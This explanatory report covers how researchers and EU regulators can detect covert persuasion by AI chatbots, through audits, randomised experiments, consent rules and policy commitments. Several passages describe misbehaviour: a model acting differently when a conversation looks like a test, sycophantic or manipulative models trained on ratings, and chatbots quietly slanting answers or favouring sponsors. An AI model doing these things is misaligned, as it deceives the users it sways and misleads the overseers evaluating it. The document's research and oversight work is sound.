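Platforms' terms of service often forbid automated accounts. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues feared that sock-puppet audits could also break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. In 2020, in a case Sandvig helped to bring, a federal court ruled that violating a website's terms for this kind of research was not a crime under that law. Companies can still block the accounts. Ibrahim's accounts paused for an hour after every ten videos to avoid detection, but TikTok shut some of them down. TikTok tightened its detection in November 2024, which ended the data collection about two months early. Unlike the University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit, these accounts deceived a company and didn't try to persuade anyone.

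A company could evade an audit with simulated users by switching off its AI's sales instruction for any account that looks automated. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them.

A language model might also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test, even if nobody planned for it to. Simulated customers tend to have no history, write tidy sentences and ask exactly what a researcher wants to know. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues avoided some of these signs by using real people's questions with the original spelling. A more thorough check would compare the answers given to simulated users with answers that real users saved and donated.

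### Simulated people and real ones

When researchers study only the chatbot's replies, their simulated users need only write messages that draw the same replies as a real person's would. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, GPT-4o refused to promote serious harm 28% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user, but 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Poungpeth and colleagues found little variation in techniques across their 15 styles of user, which is somewhat reassuring, but a language model wrote all 15. Their chatbots were partly simulated too, because the researchers told each model to write "the next response AI would make", which may differ from how it would reply to a person.

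Asking a simulated user whether it has changed its mind is much riskier. Kowal and colleagues left this out of their results, noting that researchers widely dispute whether language models reproduce human thinking well enough. Simulated users also don't have to live with their choices, such as which phone to buy.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests with simulated users can't measure whether manipulation succeeds. In their own experiments, the number of manipulative cues poorly predicted whether it did. Only a study with real people could show how many distrustful users would open the misleading articles in Hagar's audit, let alone believe them.

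## Randomised tests inside live systems

Audits of what a chatbot would tell people and logs of what people type to it do not establish that the chatbot changed anyone's mind, because people choose which chatbot to use, how often, and what to ask it.

If an assistant's heavy users favour nuclear power more than its light users do, the assistant may have persuaded them, or people who like technology may tend to like both the assistant and nuclear power. A researcher can adjust for age or education but not for unrecorded traits. If the researcher instead assigns the assistant at random, the groups with and without it will be alike on average even in those traits, so any later difference too large to be luck must come from the assistant.

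Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, surveyed active American users of X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. About a quarter used a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and the rest used the default algorithmic feed. Those using the chronological feed were older and more likely to be white and to have graduated from college. A political difference between the two groups could have come from any of these differences or from whatever led people to change the default.

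There are five main ways to randomise in a live system or something close to one.

| Design | What chance decides | What researchers measure | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test of two models | Which model each account gets | Attitudes, by survey | The developer |
| Held-back group | Which accounts keep the old model after an update | Attitudes, over weeks or months | The developer |
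| Paid or prompted use | Which assistant or setting people are asked to use | Attitudes, and whether people complied | Participants |
| Researcher-built chatbot | Which instructions the chatbot has | Attitudes and conversations | Participants, and usually a model supplier |
| Browser extension | What the extension changes on the page | Attitudes, and what people saw | Participants |

### Tests that only a developer can run

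Developers already run randomised A/B tests, but the one OpenAI ran on its sycophantic GPT-4o update compared people's reactions to the chatbot. To measure influence, a developer would have to ask both groups for their views on another subject, such as a housing policy, preferably outside the app. Heavy users are more likely to see a survey inside the app, so if one model kept people chatting for longer, the survey would reach a different mix of people in each group.

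The developer should randomise accounts rather than conversations, because otherwise most people would talk to both models. The test can't detect a slant that the two models share.

After an update, a developer can keep a random group of users on the old model for several months. This is more reliable than treating the update as a natural experiment, because it compares both groups over the same weeks, with the same events in the news. Small influences also have time to add up. However, the users kept on the old model miss the new model's improvements, which would be hard to defend if the update fixed a safety problem.

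### Paying people to change feeds

Outside researchers who can't assign accounts to different feeds themselves can pay users to switch. Without X's involvement, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and return for a second survey. The assignment switched the algorithm on for some of the 4,965 people who finished and off for others, so the study contains two experiments.

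| Change compared with people who kept their feed | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. For example, the share of people who did not view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Participants knew which feed they were on, but the researchers learned its political leaning only by analysing posts collected during the study.

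Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on political views, although that comparison included about three times as many people as the one for switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. Those who switched it on started following more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. But people who had already chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from those who hadn't, and adjusting for demographics can't rule that out.

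The same asymmetry could explain why an earlier study, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election, found no political effect from switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram. Similarly, if a chatbot developer removes a slanted instruction and users' opinions stay the same, the instruction may have changed those opinions before it was removed. A test should therefore include people who are new to the service.

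Some paid participants don't follow instructions. In the X study, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Researchers should still compare all participants by assigned group, whether or not they complied, because people who give up may differ from those who persist. The resulting estimate is usually smaller than the effect on people who complied.

Researchers could use the same method to compare two assistants, but the result would combine every difference between them. They could also compare chatbot use with no use. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal, asks whether six months of ordinary use would moderate people's politics through reasoned argument or harden them through flattery. It says no long-running field experiment has adequately tested either idea. Kalla's eight-week study doesn't answer the question,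 because every group had a chatbot.

### Building a chatbot for everyday use

A different advantage of Kalla's design is that researchers who build their own chatbot can change one instruction, leave everything else alone, and count how often the topic comes up.

The main difficulty with a chatbot built for a study is getting people to use it, since many already have an assistant they like. If participants took half of their relevant questions elsewhere, the measured effect would roughly halve. A chatbot built on a commercial model could also change partway through the study if the supplier updated the model.

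### Changing what a consenting user sees

A browser extension lets researchers alter a service that people already use, without the company's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an extension that did this for 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. The extension intercepted each batch of posts before it appeared on screen, and a language model searched it for political posts that expressed attitudes such as support for partisan violence or dislike of the other party's supporters.

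One experiment pushed these posts far down the feed, and a second inserted extra ones. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days to get a baseline. The control groups used the same extension and had the same delay of about three seconds when the feed first loaded, so the delay couldn't explain a difference between groups.

After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters on a 0–100 scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment, so they don't know how long the change lasted.

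When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. But nobody asked participants whether their feelings about the other party had changed, so the study is better evidence that people didn't notice the source of the influence than that they didn't notice its effect on them.

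Removing content worked here, although switching off X's algorithm had not. A likely reason is that the extension cut exposure to the targeted posts by 91%, even when they came from accounts people followed.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of reordering or adding posts on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. The 9,386 people in the analysis had agreed to take part but didn't know which version they had. Together, the five versions reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. This was one of ten main outcomes, so the result could be due to chance. Of the 17,095 people who installed the study's extension, only 3,739 answered the last survey.

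Neither study altered a chatbot's replies. A browser extension could do so, for instance by hiding a sponsored recommendation from a random half of its users, but it would miss anything they did in a phone app.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups and an effect of *d* standard deviations, each group needs

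*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. Since *d* is squared, an effect one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people to detect.

Surveying people before the test reduces the number of participants needed. Much of the variation in their later answers comes from differences that already existed, and researchers can adjust for these if they know each person's earlier answers. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the test needs 1 − *r*² times as many participants, which is 36% as many when *r* is 0.8.

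| Effect | People per group, no earlier survey | With an earlier survey (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (Kalla's overt conversation) | 120 | 44 |
| 0.12 SD (switching on X's algorithm) | 1,090 | 390 |
| 0.034 SD (Kalla's covert chatbot) | 13,600 | 4,900 |

If Kalla's groups had about 1,050 people each, the experiment could reliably detect a covert effect as small as 0.12 SD, or about 0.07 SD with a good earlier survey. Even with that survey, it would have detected a true effect of 0.034 SD only about a quarter of the time.

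The browser-extension study by Stray and colleagues was probably too small as well. Detecting an effect of 0.027 SD, their more exact figure, would take about 4,100 people per group, even if answers to the earlier survey had a correlation of 0.9 with answers to the later one. Small studies reach statistical significance mostly when chance exaggerates the effect, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.027 SD.

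The number of people needed also depends on the type of question. If opinion is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, detecting a shift of one percentage point takes about 39,000 people per group without an earlier survey. Averaging several questions with graded answers requires fewer people.

Researchers also have to recruit extra people to replace dropouts. In the X feed study, 82% of those who completed the first survey completed the second. At that rate, a study that needs 4,900 people in each of two groups must recruit about 12,000. If 22% stayed to the end, as in the study by Stray and colleagues, it would have to recruit about 45,000.

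Gauthier and colleagues paid each participant $3 for the two surveys and seven weeks on a feed. At that rate, 9,800 people who finished would cost about $29,000 before the survey company's fees. Piccardi and colleagues paid $20 each, which would come to nearly $200,000. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would have little difficulty finding enough people, but would have to invite many more than it needs because most people ignore surveys.

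### Hiding the question that matters

If a survey asks only about tariffs, participants will guess that the study is about tariffs. Someone whose chatbot has been defending tariffs may then make the connection and either give the answer she thinks the researchers want or reject that answer out of annoyance. People in the control group have no connection to make, so the question creates a difference between the groups.

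The first survey can also distort the results. It may prompt people to ask the chatbot about tariffs, which increases their exposure, or make them want to repeat their earlier answer, which hides a real change.

Gauthier and colleagues avoided this by asking about Ukraine and policy priorities only in the second survey, but their estimates were less precise because they didn't know each person's starting view. The alternative is to ask in both surveys and hide the question among many others. The other questions also serve as a check, because a chatbot that argued only about tariffs shouldn't have changed anyone's view of school uniforms. Researchers can test whether the first survey affected the result by leaving the tariff questions out of it for a random group.

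### A model study

Suppose an audit finds that a developer's new model speaks more favourably of nuclear power than the one it is about to replace. The developer did not intend this and wants to know whether it will change users' opinions.

Before the study starts, the developer and a team of outside researchers publish their plan. The main outcome is the average answer to five questions about nuclear power. The researchers hold the survey answers and the developer holds the list of who has which model, so neither can look for a favourable result halfway through. They recruit 12,000 adults, including many new users.

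A survey company then asks everyone 30 questions about health, sport, shopping, energy and other subjects, with the five on nuclear power spread among them. Afterwards, software gives half the participants the new model and leaves the rest on the old one for eight weeks. Nobody tells them which they have. Software also counts how often energy comes up in each group.

After eight weeks, the company asks the same 30 questions again. Participants also divide a small bonus among several charities, two of which campaign on opposite sides of nuclear power. The researchers need to test the size of the bonus first. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their book experiment, almost everyone preferred $2 to the book they had chosen. That would have left little to compare, so they offered $1.

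Only then does the survey turn to awareness. It moves from vague questions to specific ones, and people can't go back and change an answer:

1. What was the assistant like to use?
2. Which of these describe it: slow, friendly, repetitive, one-sided, too long?
3. If it was one-sided, on which subjects, and which side did it favour?
4. What did you answer about these five subjects eight weeks ago?

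Salvi and colleagues asked about bias in a similar order. The added open question identifies people who noticed the slant without prompting. The last question shows whether people whose views changed know that they did. It covers four subjects besides nuclear power, so even this question doesn't single out nuclear power.

The old model's users answer these questions too, because some people will report a slant whichever model they use. If 9% of the new model's users and 7% of the old model's users say their model favoured nuclear power, only about 2% of the new model's users noticed the difference between the models.

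The researchers compare everyone by assigned group and check whether more people dropped out of one group. With 4,900 people in each group and a correlation of 0.8 between the surveys, the margin of error would be about ±0.024 standard deviations. A result of zero would therefore rule out all but a tiny average effect over the eight weeks.

### Consent to something undisclosed

The researchers can't mention nuclear power in the consent form for this study, but they can tell participants that each of them will use one of two versions of the assistant, that the versions may present public issues differently, and that the researchers will explain the difference at the end. People can reasonably agree not to know a detail for eight weeks if they know that the researchers are withholding something.

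A study that adds deliberate persuasion should tell people more, including that the assistant may try to influence their opinions. That disclosure closely resembles the general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, which cut persuasion by an estimated 48%. If the consent form reduced a 0.034 SD shift by the same proportion, detecting the smaller shift would take about 18,000 people per group instead of 4,900.

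The real loss would probably be smaller, because most conversations would take place days or weeks after people had read the form. The disclosure that reduced persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* stayed above and below the message window throughout. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found no clear loss from advance notice. The comparison stays fair because both groups sign the same form, but it measures the effect on people who have had some warning.

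Asking for consent also changes who takes part, especially when the study is intrusive. About 85% of the active X users whom Gauthier and colleagues screened agreed to join, but only 13% of those who completed the first survey ran an extension that recorded their feeds, even though they were offered extra money. Some of the others may not have had a suitable computer.

#### Debriefing and correction

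In the debriefing, researchers should tell participants which version they had, how it differed and what the study was testing, and let them withdraw their data. They must also contact the people who dropped out. If a study lost as many participants as Stray and colleagues' did, a debriefing at the end of the last survey would miss more than three quarters of the people who installed the extension.

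Explaining the persuasion to people may not undo it, as the autocomplete experiments showed. Rebutting specific false claims worked for Costello and colleagues, so researchers should use the conversation records to correct any false claims each person was told. If the assistant used only true but one-sided arguments, researchers should supply the arguments it left out. They can then repeat the main question to see whether the group's answers have returned to the control group's level.

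#### When to stop early

Researchers should decide before the study what would make them stop it early, such as a large shift in opinion or signs of distress. Someone independent has to check the results as they arrive, because the researchers shouldn't know who is in which group.

Checking results repeatedly during a test makes a false alarm more likely. Five looks at the data, each at the 5% level, give about a 14% chance of at least one. Researchers should therefore use a stricter threshold before announcing that persuasion works. They can accept weaker evidence when stopping for harm, since a needless stop wastes only money and time. The stopping rules should also cover individuals, so that someone who mentions suicide, for example, leaves the experiment at once.

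### Testing without consent

The best argument for testing without consent is that companies change their models anyway. A developer that gives everyone a new model exposes all its users to whatever influence the model has, and learns little about that influence. Keeping a random 1% of users on the old model adds hardly any risk and could reveal a harm to the other 99%. Asking for consent would alert users to the test and exclude those who refuse, who may respond differently from those who agree.

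People who don't know about an experiment can't refuse to take part or withdraw. They may be making a decision about their health or money that the researchers know nothing about, and if they don't notice the persuasion, they won't complain. Debriefing them afterwards doesn't restore that choice, as the dispute over the Reddit experiment made clear.

Whether existing platform practice justifies a test depends on what the researchers add. Gauthier and colleagues only asked people to use a setting that X offers everyone. Piccardi and colleagues argue that their study introduced no extra risks, because platforms already rearrange feeds and every inserted post was already on X. This is convincing for participants who saw fewer hostile posts, but less so for those who saw more, because they reported more anger and sadness while using the feed and felt colder towards the other party afterwards.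 They had, however, agreed to take part.

A developer choosing between two models it would be willing to release can reasonably assign users to them at random after a general notice, as long as surveys are voluntary and it publishes the results. Adding a hidden instruction to persuade is different because it influences users only for the sake of the experiment, so researchers should get their consent even if that makes the result less realistic. If a live system already contains such an instruction, researchers can often avoid this problem by removing it for a random group, which measures its influence without steering anyone who wasn't already being steered.

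## Who has the data and who is obliged to look

A developer could start the nuclear power study almost at once. Unlike outside researchers, it already has the accounts, both models, the software that assigns models to accounts and a record of every conversation, and it knows what instructions its products run on and who pays to advertise in them.

Outside researchers usually need a company's permission to get any of the data. Jaidka and Ahmed could study the covert comments on r/changemyview only because Reddit let the moderators release them. Developers have little reason to publish evidence that their products change people's minds without their noticing. They can announce when they find nothing and stay silent when they find a problem, so voluntary reports will tend to be reassuring.

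A law can require companies to look for covert persuasion or to let others look for it. Three sets of European Union rules are relevant, and none of them requires someone to complain first.

| Rule | Main duty | What can set it in motion | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not to use harmful manipulative techniques | An authority's own decision, or a complaint | Enforceable since August 2025 |
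| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | To assess and monitor the risk of harmful manipulation | The release of one of the most advanced models | Commission can enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | To assess risks to society and give researchers data | Designation as a very large service, then a researcher's request | Applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 |

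### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

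The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the list of techniques broadly. A subliminal technique is one that leaves people unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effect on their decisions or opinions. Most of the examples are images or sounds too brief or faint to notice, but one is misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. A chatbot that describes every book flatly except the sponsored one arguably does something similar.

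The guidelines cover manipulation even if nobody intended it. A system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings from people, as they did for the model that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated feedback. The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the developer has taken suitable precautions.

The harm condition excludes most of the covert persuasion that researchers have measured. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. Buying a $7 novel costs each shopper far too little to qualify, however many shoppers buy one. A one-point shift in a million people's opinions of a tariff is also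 far too small, and it isn't clearly any of the four kinds of harm. The scam products in the imagined purchases that Sabour and colleagues studied come closer, because the guidelines give the example of a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and causes heavy losses.

The Act's introductory text adds that ordinary advertising that complies with other laws is not harmful manipulation in itself. Consumer law therefore seems to fit the book shop better. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, an authority needs to show only that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to make an average consumer make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The authority does not have to show significant harm.

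### Proving an effect that the victim missed

According to the European Commission, authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. A researcher who has audited a chatbot could therefore complain on behalf of users who noticed nothing.

The authority needs enough evidence that the effect is likely, based on scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life impact, but it doesn't have to prove that the effect has already happened. The guidelines take the concept of the average consumer from consumer law, where it is not a statistical test, so nobody has to show that a minimum percentage of people were affected. If the manipulation is personalised, the authority can consider particular individuals instead. That would matter for a model that gives harmful advice to 2% of its users, because the average user would get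 good advice.

A case could combine an audit showing that the live chatbot uses a technique with a randomised experiment showing that the technique changes people's choices. Neither requires a victim who noticed anything. The truth of every statement would not be a complete defence, because the EU's Court of Justice has held, in a consumer case, that accurate information can mislead through the way it is presented.

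An experiment of this kind shows that people's choices changed, but the chatbot could have changed them by giving people good reasons. To show that the chatbot impaired people's ability to decide, the authority would have to use the transcripts to argue that its methods did this.

Significant harm is harder to demonstrate. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes partly because researchers can't justify inflicting real harm on participants. With a scam, the harm is obvious once people are shown to choose the product. But slower damage, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot, would probably be discovered through people who had been hurt and had traced the harm to the chatbot. The harm condition can therefore make a case depend on complaints, even though the law doesn't require a complaint.

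The guidelines also treat a visible notice that users are talking to an AI as reducing the risk of deception, though according to a footnote, people may sometimes be manipulated despite it. The experiments on source labels suggest this could happen often.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are non-binding and that the Court of Justice gives the final interpretation.

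About a year after the bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them, and described enforcement as scattered among many national bodies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended Article 5 to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Its stated reasons for the change do not mention manipulation of people's decisions.

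### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act by following the Code of Practice. They can also choose another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those who follow the Code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An appendix to the Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, with particular attention to influence that people can't reasonably detect. This description is much closer to covert persuasion than the wording of Article 5.

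The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before they release a model. The developer has to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, explain why the risk is acceptable, and supply the system prompt. The AI Office would therefore see an instruction to favour a sponsor if the developer had put it in its own system prompt. But a book shop that builds its chatbot on the same model writes its own instructions, which the developer's report would not contain.

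The developer must also monitor the model after release. The Code gives eleven examples of how to do this. Several, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, depend on someone noticing a problem. Others, such as analysing logs in ways that protect privacy or supporting studies by independent researchers, don't require this. None of the examples is a randomised comparison of users' views.

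Under the Code, developers' monitoring must gather information about a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" seems to let a developer count manipulative cues in transcripts without measuring whether anyone changed their mind. A regulator could reply that the Code separately requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and that experiments with thousands of people are now the state of the art for manipulation. The Code also lists surveys on how models affect people as one of many options.

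Incident reporting is unlikely to reveal covert persuasion, because a shift in opinion that nobody noticed would rarely count as a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

Developers who follow the Code must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as at least as safe as a comparable one. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These requirements remove some of the obstacles that auditors face, such as blocked accounts and legal threats. But they don't give evaluators access to the model's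 users or their conversations, so evaluators can find a manipulative technique without being able to tell how many people it has influenced.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from developers, demand access to their models and have models recalled. It could therefore ask a developer what it has done to measure manipulation, even if no user has complained.

### Researcher access to ChatGPT's data

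The Digital Services Act (DSA) predates ChatGPT and was written mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines. ChatGPT came under the Act's stricter rules for very large online search engines on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it as one. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. The Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it both talks with users and searches the web. By January 2027 OpenAI must comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being.

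Whether these duties cover all of ChatGPT is uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience and many conversations involve no search. They compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment. This matters for covert persuasion because a conversation about whether to leave a partner usually won't set off a web search, though a request for the best phone often will.

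Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(4) lets officially vetted researchers request data to study risks to society or judge whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) also covers unvetted researchers, including those at non-profit groups, but only for data publicly accessible on the service. Since most conversations with ChatGPT are private, the second route will probably yield little about persuasion.

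A vetted researcher could request records from before and after a model update, or the results of tests that OpenAI had already run. Both requests would raise privacy questions or trade secret objections. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but does not let them assign users to different models. If OpenAI has never asked randomly assigned users for their opinions, there is no record of those opinions to request.

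The rules on advertising may be more useful. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. It will have to publish a searchable record of those ads and include its advertising system in its risk assessment. Auditors testing whether advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations could use the record to see when a brand's ads first ran.

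The Commission designated Reddit on the same day. Researchers studying covert AI accounts there will be able to request data through the DSA instead of waiting for Reddit to approve a release.

### What developers have promised

Of the three large American developers, Google DeepMind has given manipulation the most formal place in its safety policy. In September 2025 it added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe, large-scale harm. It first published results from the Gemini 3 Pro experiments in the documents released with the model.

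Akbulut and colleagues explain that such tests concentrate on a model's behaviour because developers can reliably observe that before release, but not the model's effects on real users. Counting manipulative cues turned out to be a poor guide to those effects, which strengthens the case for also measuring the effects after release.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. The new version reserved tracking for risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

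These measures are better suited to a campaign or a foreign government that misuses ChatGPT than to a slant that nobody intended, because an unintended slant involves no misuse to investigate. A test that favours immediate harm is also poorly suited to influence that builds up slowly, although OpenAI could fairly answer that such influence doesn't belong in a framework for catastrophes.

Anthropic relies mostly on rules for the model. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat any reluctance to disclose how it is influencing someone as a warning sign. Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy up to 2025 had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion. Anthropic has looked for harm after release, in its study of 1.5 million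 conversations, but publishing that study does not commit the company to repeating it.

None of these policies commits a company to surveying users after release or comparing the views of randomly assigned groups. DeepMind's experiments come closest in method, but they used paid participants and were designed to test a model before release. The firmest commitment to check for manipulation after release is in the Code of Practice, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed in 2025. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess and monitor harmful manipulation for European regulators, although it removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code was published.
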